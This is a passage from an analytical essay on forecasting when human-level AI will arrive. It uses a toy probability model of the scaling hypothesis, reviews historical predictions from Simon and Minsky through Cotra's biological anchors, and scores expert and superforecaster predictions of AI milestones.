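A toy example with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that if scaling suffices, the median wait for superintelligence is 5 years, and if it doesn't, the median wait is 30 years because researchers have to find something new. Let both waits be exponential, meaning that the chance of still waiting halves every 5 years in one case and every 30 in the other. For a person who gives probability $p$ to scaling being enough, the chance of still waiting after $t$ years is

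$$P(T > t) = p\,2^{-t/5} + (1-p)\,2^{-t/30}$$

and the median is the time at which this falls to 50%.

| Confidence that scaling suffices | Chance within 5 years | Median wait | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 42% | 6 years | 33 years |
| 50% | 30% | 11 years | 70 years |
| 20% | 19% | 21 years | 90 years |

The three people in the table agree on how long AI will take if scaling suffices and how long if it doesn't. They differ only in $p$, yet their medians are up to 15 years apart. A gap this large can arise without financial interest or peer pressure.

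The believer and the doubter differ less about the near future than their medians suggest. The doubter puts the chance of superintelligence within five years at almost 20%, a little under half the believer's figure. The believer still sees a 10% chance that it will take more than 33 years, because scaling has a 20% chance of failing, which would mean a long delay.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the 30-year figure, which is a reasonable guess for someone who thinks language models are the main reason to expect AGI soon. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in the ten years after present methods fizzle out, and the wait is exponentially distributed, the median wait is 31 years. Someone who expects a replacement method sooner would get a much smaller gap.

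A survey could test whether inference is the whole explanation by also asking, "Suppose that scaling does suffice. When will superintelligence arrive?" Believers and doubters in the toy example would both answer five years, and would differ only when the question was asked without that condition. If real believers still gave earlier dates than doubters with the condition, something besides their view of scaling would have to explain the difference, perhaps a general optimism about technology or a higher estimate of how fast companies can build data centres.

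Inference also predicts that people who change their minds about scaling will change their dates soon afterwards. But people can change their dates for other reasons. In November 2026 Lifland, Christiano and Patel all moved their dates earlier, largely because of evidence that AI was speeding up AI research or could soon do so. In the formula, they shortened the waits and needn't have changed $p$.

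### Other reasons for a link

Using an unreleased model every day may lead someone to think both that present methods can still yield large gains and that AGI is near. The two beliefs would then go together because they have the same cause. If so, people with equal access should mostly agree, and outsiders should catch up when the company releases the model. Outsiders do catch up to some extent, as the response to AI's mathematical results showed. It is more doubtful that people with equal access agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Access therefore can't be the full explanation, though it may still shift the average forecast.

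AI companies attract people who already believe in what they are building. This selection would make their staff differ from academics on both questions even if working there changed nobody's mind. Researchers could test this by surveying new employees in their first week and again two years later. If selection is responsible, employees will arrive with their beliefs and keep them, whereas a change after they join would suggest that the work is responsible.

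Industry researchers were not especially keen on scaling in either of the surveys that break down answers by profession. In Field's sample, they were slightly less keen than academics. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, the weakest of the ten strongest correlations between a personal characteristic and an opinion was 0.19, and none of the ten was between working in industry and the scaling statement. But "industry" includes many people outside the few companies that train the largest models. Someone who maintains a bank's fraud detector, for example, has no particular reason to believe in scaling.

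Financial interest could lead people both to believe in scaling and to predict early dates, because AI companies gain if investors believe that more chips will soon produce AGI. If so, the two beliefs should occur together most often in people who own shares or raise money, while people raising money for a rival method should doubt scaling but still promise early results. Researchers could test this by comparing what employees say in public with what they say in a confidential survey, or by checking whether their forecasts change after they sell their shares.

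Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were together spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, while Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade. Even spending this large may not be independent evidence that the companies believe their own forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the companies investing most often have the most aggressive forecasts, so each can end up justifying the other. A company may also spend heavily without expecting AGI soon, just to keep a competitor from getting there first.

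Conformity may explain why believers in scaling predict earlier dates. Critics describe the people who expect AGI soon as a small subculture whose members argue over whether it will take three years or seven and treat outside sceptics as a joke. A newcomer to such a group would pick up belief in scaling and an early date together. Defenders reply that the enthusiasm reaches well beyond the subculture, and that leading AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think more highly of language models than Yann LeCun does.

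If researchers conform, their answers should follow what they think their colleagues believe. The language researchers surveyed in 2022 guessed, on average, that 47% of the field would agree that scaling suffices. Only 17% did, which made this the largest error in the survey. If respondents had been adjusting their opinions to what they thought the whole field believed, more of them should have agreed. They may still have been conforming to a smaller group, such as their own laboratory, which the survey didn't ask about.

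In an experiment in Field's survey, respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned texts, and rated the statements again. One text was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a well-known essay that argues from scaling trends that AGI is a few years away. Another was an ordinary magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor catastrophe. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. One reader compared talk of repeated tenfold improvements to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's habit of counting transistors until they matched the number of neurons in a brain.

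Field takes the result as a sign that people hold settled outlooks and don't revise their beliefs one argument at a time. That would be some evidence against inference, because someone who infers a date from scaling should respond to an argument about scaling. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, which is too few to detect a small effect, and most of them had probably seen the argument before.

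**Reasoning backwards from the date.** A person may come to expect AGI by 2030 for some unrelated reason, for example because they trust a friend at an AI company, and then conclude that scaling must be enough since there isn't time for anything else. This can be perfectly sound. In the toy example, someone who is only 20% sure that scaling suffices sees a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives within five years through scaling and about a 9% chance that it arrives in that time some other way. If they learned for certain that it would arrive within five years, their confidence that scaling suffices should rise to

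$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.187} \approx 53\%$$

To tell this apart from ordinary inference, a survey would have to follow people over time and record which belief changed first. A single round of questions can't do it, because the two beliefs would be correlated whichever came first.

These explanations can all be true at once. An engineer might join a company because they believe in scaling, see a new model that strengthens the belief, receive shares, and spend their evenings with colleagues who think the same. If a survey then found that the engineer expected AGI in 2028, it couldn't show how much each of these influences had contributed.

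### People who break the pattern

The exceptions show which step in the argument from scaling to an early date a person can reject. They also allow a rough test of the other explanations.

Between about 2018 and 2021, some people who took scaling seriously concluded that AGI was probably a long way off. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the computing power of the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. If that continued, a single run would cost around $1 trillion by 2025, more than any company could pay. So unless AGI arrived before 2025, they expected the trend to break and AI to enter a "winter", a period of shrinking funding and interest.

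The reasoning was sound, but the growth rate, a doubling every 3.4 months, was probably too high. Later estimates put the doubling time at roughly 6 to 10 months. Over seven years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies computing power by 27 million, while doubling every 8 months multiplies it by only about 1,450. The slower growth was good news for anyone hoping for AGI, because companies could afford to sustain it for longer. Each unit of computing power also produced more improvement than the first scaling laws had suggested.

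80,000 Hours now makes the same kind of argument with a later date. It expects progress to slow after about 2030 unless AI can sustain it. Someone who believes in scaling can still expect a long wait if they think AI will be not quite capable of sustaining progress by then.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model estimated when companies could afford enough computing power to match various estimates based on the human brain, and assumed that this would suffice for AGI. That assumption is close to the scaling hypothesis, yet the model's median date was around 2050. Later versions with faster growth in algorithms and computing power gave dates nearer 2030, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They still assumed that enough computing power would suffice, so the shift of about 20 years came from the new growth estimates.

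Ege Erdil rejects a different step, the one from rapid progress on benchmarks to early dates. He has argued publicly for timelines of several decades, though his median for full automation is now 2040. Epoch AI uses him to show how someone can expect benchmark scores to climb quickly and still predict late dates, because they think the scores are weak evidence of how close AI is to doing everything people do. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031 when the two were compared.

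Erdil also fits poorly with some of the rival explanations, under which his work on scaling laws and his stake in an automation start-up should both have pushed him towards an early date. One person can't refute a claim about averages, but his case shows that neither expertise nor financial interest is enough by itself to produce an early forecast.

LeCun is an exception among the skeptics of scaling. He rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence and has proposed a different design that learns abstract representations by observation. But in 2024 he said that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade". If that is a forecast, it implies about 2034 or sooner, well before the median LEAP expert's date for AGI, which is around the middle of the century. He may have meant it as a minimum, since he added that the distribution has a long tail and that it could take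 much longer.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, likewise expects superintelligence to come from a method other than today's language models. For someone with this view, the date depends almost entirely on how long the other method takes. If that method's median wait in the toy example is 10 years instead of 30, a person who is only 10% sure that scaling suffices has a median forecast of about 9 years, much nearer to the strong believer's 6 than to the doubter's 21.

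One argument for a short wait is that experiments on the scale of a human brain have become cheap. By a rough estimate, a brain performs about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime, and a training run of that size costs around $200,000, which might fall to $30,000 within five years. Many small teams could then afford to test new ideas at that scale. But neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its basic learning algorithm, if it has one, and evolution used far more computation to produce the brain than a brain performs in a lifetime.

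Cases like these suggest a way to test for conformity without a new survey. Some people moved their dates to within a decade because language models were improving so quickly. If they then decide that language models are a dead end, they should return to a later date, unless they have a separate argument for the early one, such as that experiments are cheap. Anyone who keeps the early date without such an argument is probably repeating a number that their circle takes for granted.

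## How past dates for human-level AI fared

People who doubt the early dates often point out that researchers have promised human-level AI before. Forecasters have named years for it since the 1950s, and every date that has passed was too early. But the forecasters went wrong in different ways. The pioneers of the 1960s relied on their own judgement, while later forecasters mostly extrapolated the growth of computing power. The best-known forecast made in 2020 now looks too late.

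### Simon, Good and Minsky

The most quoted early forecast comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, who wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the sentence to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), which draws on the original texts of many old forecasts and was written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960.

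In context, Simon's forecast sounds milder. He went on to name jobs that people would keep because machines had less of an advantage in them, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. But Simon did say that machines would be technically capable of all work by 1980, and they were still far from that.

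In 1959 I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he put the intelligence explosion in 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century, and by 1970 his date was about 1994, give or take ten years. Over those 11 years, his central estimate moved 15 years later, from 1979 to 1994.

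Good's 1962 argument sounds modern. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but going from there to a baby Newton's potential would add only a small percentage to the cost. Good had no way to measure how far anyone was from building the lizard-level machine.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years.

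Minsky probably never said this. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". The journalist, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot could explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. One of the robot's developers said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes Minsky as saying it was "hard to say how close we are" to machines with real intelligence, which fits his denial.

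Minsky recalled in the 1990s that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of either man saying anything like this before 1977, so Minsky may have been remembering a more cautious view he adopted later. His 1967 forecast of success within a generation is not in dispute, and it was wrong by any ordinary definition of a generation.

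Others in computing were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. When Minsky bet at a 1961 panel that computers would eventually read handwriting faster than people, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, told *Fortune* readers about "the colossal job that remains to be done".

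In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer. Only the last group, which was also the largest, was right.

Muehlhauser thinks that if he had studied the question at the time for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists, he might well have shared their optimism. With more than 40 hours of study, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, though he concedes that nobody can now read the old arguments without knowing how things turned out.

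### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

Historians often count the AI boom of the early 1980s as a second round of broken promises. Muehlhauser thinks those promises were mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow task. The collection of old forecasts he used contains only three individual dates for human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three came from extrapolating computing power.

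In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach human-level AI around 2010. He estimated how much calculation a brain does and extended the historical growth of computing power until a machine could match it. Supercomputers reached his target of ten trillion operations per second in the early 2000s, but human-level AI did not follow.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, explain this kind of failure by separating "grind" from "insight". People can forecast grind, which takes money and steady work, fairly well, but nobody can say when an insight will come. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which was proposed in 1859 and was still unproven when they wrote, with no way to date its solution. Moravec's hardware forecast was about grind, but his AI forecast also assumed that no insight was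 missing.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil used a similar method in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and arrived at 2029. Armstrong and Sotala quote a checkable version of his forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also reasoned from the growth of computing power and in the early 2010s predicted a date of about 2028.

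Kurzweil's and Legg's dates once seemed extreme and now look ordinary, or even a little late to some forecasters. If AGI does arrive in 2028 or 2029, they will deserve some credit for expecting computing power to matter so much. But Moravec used much the same reasoning and was too early by at least 16 years. The method estimates when hardware will be powerful enough, and the forecaster still has to guess how much longer the software will take.

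### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy tried to treat software and hardware together. It forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes the method. Cotra began with how much computation a human brain does, then estimated how much it would take to train a neural network that does as much when it runs. She reduced that figure over time as algorithms improved, and looked for the year in which someone could afford what was left. In symbols, the milestone arrives in the first year $t$ when

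$$S(t)\,Q(t) \;\ge\; \frac{C_{2020}}{A(t)}$$

$S$ is how many dollars a developer will spend on one training run, and $Q$ is how many operations a dollar buys. $C_{2020}$ is how many operations the training would take with 2020 methods, and $A$ is how many times more efficient algorithms have become since 2020.

Nobody knows $C_{2020}$, so Cotra made several guesses by analogy with biology and took a weighted average. The largest was the total computation that animal brains had performed during evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. The more modest guesses started from one human brain but differed in whether they assumed an AI would have to learn from tasks lasting seconds or years.

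Critics at the time attacked these analogies, but the analogies turned out not to matter much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from early 2026, the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel, and removing all but the most plausible barely changes the result.

The growth rates mattered far more. The retrospective draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. Her model had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, and the true figure was about 10.7. If the gap to be closed is twelve orders of magnitude, as the retrospective suggests, it takes almost 22 years at the first rate and under 12 at the second. (Cotra's median of around 2050 was later still, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow.)

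Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation. But she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and they became three times as efficient each year. That underestimate accounts for roughly three-quarters of her error on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra's main evidence for how fast algorithms improve was a study of image classifiers. It found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, with 44 times less computation, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at transformative AI. Later work suggested that she should have raised it, since algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain. Even the unadjusted figure would have been much too low. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

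In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040. The next year Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research to her model, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030.

Some critics had come close to the real problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs. He mainly meant Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but he also pointed out that little work had gone into the estimate for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, objected that Cotra had entered key growth rates as single numbers instead of ranges, which made the model too confident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the typical forecast made at the start of 2026.

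A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a less flattering explanation, that social pressure had perhaps more or less settled the answer in advance. In that case, given a better figure for algorithms, Cotra would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. A defender replied that she had little freedom, because only one suitable study existed. But the commenter noted that her 2022 revision contained about five changes that brought the date closer, none of them simply a higher rate for algorithms. Cotra attributed the revision mainly to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people". The revision shows that the model could have produced an earlier date, but not that pressure shaped the original one.

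Transformative AI had not arrived when the retrospective appeared, so Astral Codex Ten compared Cotra's date with newer forecasts rather than with an outcome. So far, only the growth rates in her forecast have been shown to be wrong. Her date of 2050 could still be right, for example if progress stalls after 2030.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala studied a whole collection of predictions because individual cases are easy to pick to suit an argument. Researchers had gathered 257 AI predictions published since 1950, of which 95 gave some sort of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range.

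Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 experts (34%) had predicted human-level AI in 16 to 25 years, as had 13 of 33 non-experts (39%). A forecast of about twenty years is convenient because it makes the work sound important but will not embarrass the forecaster for most of a career. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of on a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by each person's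 occupation.

| Group | Predicted a wait of 10–25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Every group but the last still favored predictions that human-level AI was about twenty years away, though the numbers are small. The groups also differ a good deal, so the evidence no longer supports the original claim that expertise makes no difference. But nobody has shown that the experts were more accurate.

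The preference doesn't have to mean that people were protecting their careers. Suppose someone in 1970 thought AI needed one great discovery, with a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The median wait is then 20 years. If no one has made the discovery by 1990 and the person has learned nothing new, the median wait is still 20 years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the same point in general terms. Such a forecaster is consistent, but the forecast contains almost no information about when AI will arrive.

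A second popular theory holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. The writer Kevin Kelly named it the Maes–Garreau law. It is based on a comparison by Pattie Maes of MIT, who reportedly looked at people's ages and when they predicted that humans would upload their minds to computers, and found that the dates fell around each person's seventieth birthday. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept the data from this comparison.

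Past predictions contradict the theory that people expect human-level AI to arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The theory also implies that older people should predict shorter waits. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which cut the collection to 65 entries by removing duplicates and other unsuitable ones, found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero.

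Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that the 15 predictions already known to have failed looked much like the rest, and suspected that recent forecasts had the same flaws. AI Impacts thinks this inference is mistaken. If ten people predicted AI in 10 years, ten in 20 and ten in 30, in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, then 60 of the 90 predictions would have failed by the end of 2010. Half of those failures would be ten-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions were. Failed predictions should therefore include a larger share of short-range ones than the whole collection does, even if forecasters keep predicting in the same way. If the two groups look alike, later forecasters must have been predicting differently from earlier ones.

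AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waits for human-level AI. The six from before 1980 were more optimistic. All six predicted a wait shorter than the collection's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The 1972 survey was much less optimistic than those six.

The collection was not a fair sample of opinion. MIRI, the research institute that commissioned it, acknowledges that people who thought AI was close were more likely to say so in public. AI Impacts found that the dates in public statements were about a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the entries came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

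### What the failures say about today's dates

Until someone builds human-level AI, every forecast whose date has passed must have been too early. A list of failed forecasts drawn up in 2029 would look the same whether human-level AI was going to arrive in 2030 or in 2130. We can therefore infer little from the list's length about how close human-level AI is, though the failures are good evidence that confident experts can be badly wrong.

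The time that has passed carries some information. One simple rule assumes that the present is equally likely to be any point in the total wait. After $n$ years without success, the chance of success in the next $m$ years is then

$$P = \frac{m}{n+m}$$

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI for 70 years, since about 1956. Someone who knew nothing else about AI could reasonably start with a 12.5% chance (10/80) that they will succeed in the next ten years.

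But the rule can count effort instead of years. If the next decade will bring as much research as the past seventy years combined, the chance is 50%. If the rule counts effective compute, and that grows twelvefold a year, next year will bring far more than all of history, and the chance is over 90%. By that measure, the rule would have given over 90% in each recent year and been wrong every time. The past failures are evidence against the view that a large increase in computing power must be enough by itself, but they are much weaker evidence about which of the other two figures is the better starting point.

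The evidence has also changed since Minsky's day. In 1961 he thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than that machine. The pioneers had a few programs that played games or proved simple theorems, and no way to measure how far they were from human-level AI. Today's forecasters have decades of data on computing power, tests they can use to compare successive models, and systems that companies pay to use.

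Early AI researchers were also impressed by their evidence. When Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, it was in "explosive growth", and he wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. When he returned a few years later, the methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on bigger problems. METR's finding that current models do worse on messy tasks and matters of judgement is uncomfortably similar. One difference is that the bigger problems now include hundreds of open questions in mathematics.

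Forecasters have also begun to move their dates earlier. Good's date slipped by more years than had passed. Cotra's moved ten years earlier in two years, and published researchers brought their date for high-level machine intelligence forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A forecaster who always says "twenty years" would move the date one year later every year, so "AI is always twenty years away" no longer describes what forecasters say. The recent changes don't prove that the new dates are right, since a shift in mood can lead people to shorten their forecasts together.

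Forecasts of early dates also fail sooner than forecasts of late ones. A forecast of 1980 has been wrong for 46 years, while a forecast of 2060 or "never" can't be judged yet. Many long-range forecasts are too vague to judge at all, according to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. A tally of failures may therefore make caution look better than it deserves. For example, Muehlhauser finds the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of the methods of the day largely correct and impressive in hindsight. But Armstrong summarises Dreyfus as also claiming that AI had nearly reached its limit, which was as wrong as Simon's predictions.

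Forecasts that put human-level AI too late can do harm before anyone can check them. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* charges that Open Philanthropy and its allies held badly reasoned timelines, and that these determined which work was funded. A funder who planned for 1980 lost money and some credibility, but if human-level AI arrives around 2030, one who planned for 2050 will have lost most of the time available to prepare.

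## How forecasts of AI milestones fared

Every predicted date for human-level AI that has passed was too early, because nobody has built it yet. Forecasts of smaller steps, such as an AI that writes a good school essay or wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, can also turn out too late, and enough of them can now be checked to look for a pattern. Since about 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. Their record on AI's effects outside the tests is more mixed.

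### Two rounds of the researcher survey

In 2016 ESPAI, the survey of published AI researchers, asked about 32 narrow tasks as well as human-level AI. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a well-funded laboratory could, within a year, build an AI to do it. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked the answers in February 2023 and judged that AI had publicly done 10 of the 32 tasks, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The researchers' probabilities implied that about 9 would be feasible by then.

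Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. If they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, or to be achieved one and a half times as fast, they would have scored about 0.27 either way. So they had the overall pace about right.

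The experts were less accurate about which tasks AI would achieve first. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which also implies about nine successes, would have scored roughly 0.22, not much worse than the experts. Levermore's method slightly understated the experts' accuracy because it rounded most of their probabilities down. AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and slower at games and robotics.

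Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), graded the same survey by its median dates and was just as impressed. Six milestones had come before their median dates and six were late. The researchers had predicted that AI would write a passable high-school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right. Events fell outside their 90% range only once. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, and it had not.

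ESPAI repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and this time the answers were poor. By Alexander's count, AI did nine of the tasks earlier than the median date and none later. No task could yet be late, because he graded the forecasts in mid-2023 and none of the 2022 medians fell before 2024, but the early ones are still embarrassing. AI had already done three of the nine when the survey went out. For example, a poker program called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median respondent expected that level of play in 2027. ChatGPT did five more within three months of the survey's close, though the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

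Alexander suspects that respondents were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as five to ten for a problem of middling difficulty, rather than predicting a date, and would have chosen the same number in any year. Such a forecast can still look prescient if the event happens to arrive on time. The data partly support him. If respondents had always given the same number of years, their forecast dates would have slipped by six years between 2016 and 2022, whereas fixed dates would not have moved. The median slip was three years. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, so this mostly compares different people.

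The 2016 forecasts also look less accurate now than they did in 2023, with very large errors in both directions, which can still average out to near zero. The median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, which still looked reasonable in 2023 because AI had done nothing of the sort. Models have since solved hundreds of open problems, so that forecast was about 40 years too late. The researchers also expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021 or 2022, but Ege Erdil, the sceptic who debated Kokotajlo in November, expects a robot that folds at about human speed only in 2027.

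The most striking miss is in the latest round. In December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI did so in September 2026, about 28 years early.

Other groups did somewhat better on the same kind of event, though not well. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The panel's experts gave about 10% for 2027. Todd, who sits on the panel, gave 7% by the end of 2027 and calls that estimate "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new insight.

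### Metaculus and the 2022 tournament

Forecasters on Metaculus have done better than chance on AI but worse than on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus forecasts beat a simple formula based only on how often similar events had happened before, but their margin was about 30% smaller on the AI questions. That could mean AI is hard to forecast, or just that the site's questions about it are harder.

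Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress in 2019, and 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall bias, because underestimates of benchmark scores offset overestimates of the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. We can probably learn little about AI from the errors on computing power, since several of the worst came from a temporary spike in the price of graphics chips.

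In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began a smaller experiment with paid forecasters. They predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by the middle of 2022. It scored 50.3%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reviews a forecast he had made himself a year earlier, with his reasons written down. The actual MATH score, 69.6%, was near the middle of his distribution, but his reasoning was a little less accurate. He had expected only some of the improvements he listed to happen, and most did. He had also forgotten that larger models would be trained on more data, and that the next model to set the record might lack some of the previous one's specialised training.

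The largest comparison of experts with superforecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which had 169 participants. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of those 38 were about what AI could do, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

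| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams from school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, but the superforecasters more. For each of the four results, the experts had given a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters had. Multiplied together, these ratios favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that treats the four results as independent. They weren't, because all of them depended on language models improving quickly. If they amount to a single surprise, the experts' advantage is closer to 3 to 1. Someone who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 should now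 trust the experts more on AI, but how much more depends on how correlated the four results were, which nobody has measured.

The superforecasters erred partly because they missed recent news. Steinhardt points out that in the first stage of the tournament they gave a MATH score above 55% in 2024 only a 5% chance. The model Minerva had raised the record from about 7% to 50% in July 2022, but many of them apparently hadn't noticed or had run out of time to respond.

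The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since both groups expected renewable hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and a typical individual in either did worse than an algorithm that just extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The comparison with the algorithm is still a reason for caution about adjusting AI trends by intuition.

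### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters who follow AI closely did much better over a single year. In late 2024 and early 2025, the 421 respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median predictions with what happened. Some respondents also gave an 80% range for each answer. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of those ranges would contain the true value.

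| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
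| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, but the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Judging by respondents' written reasons, many had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of attracting scrutiny.

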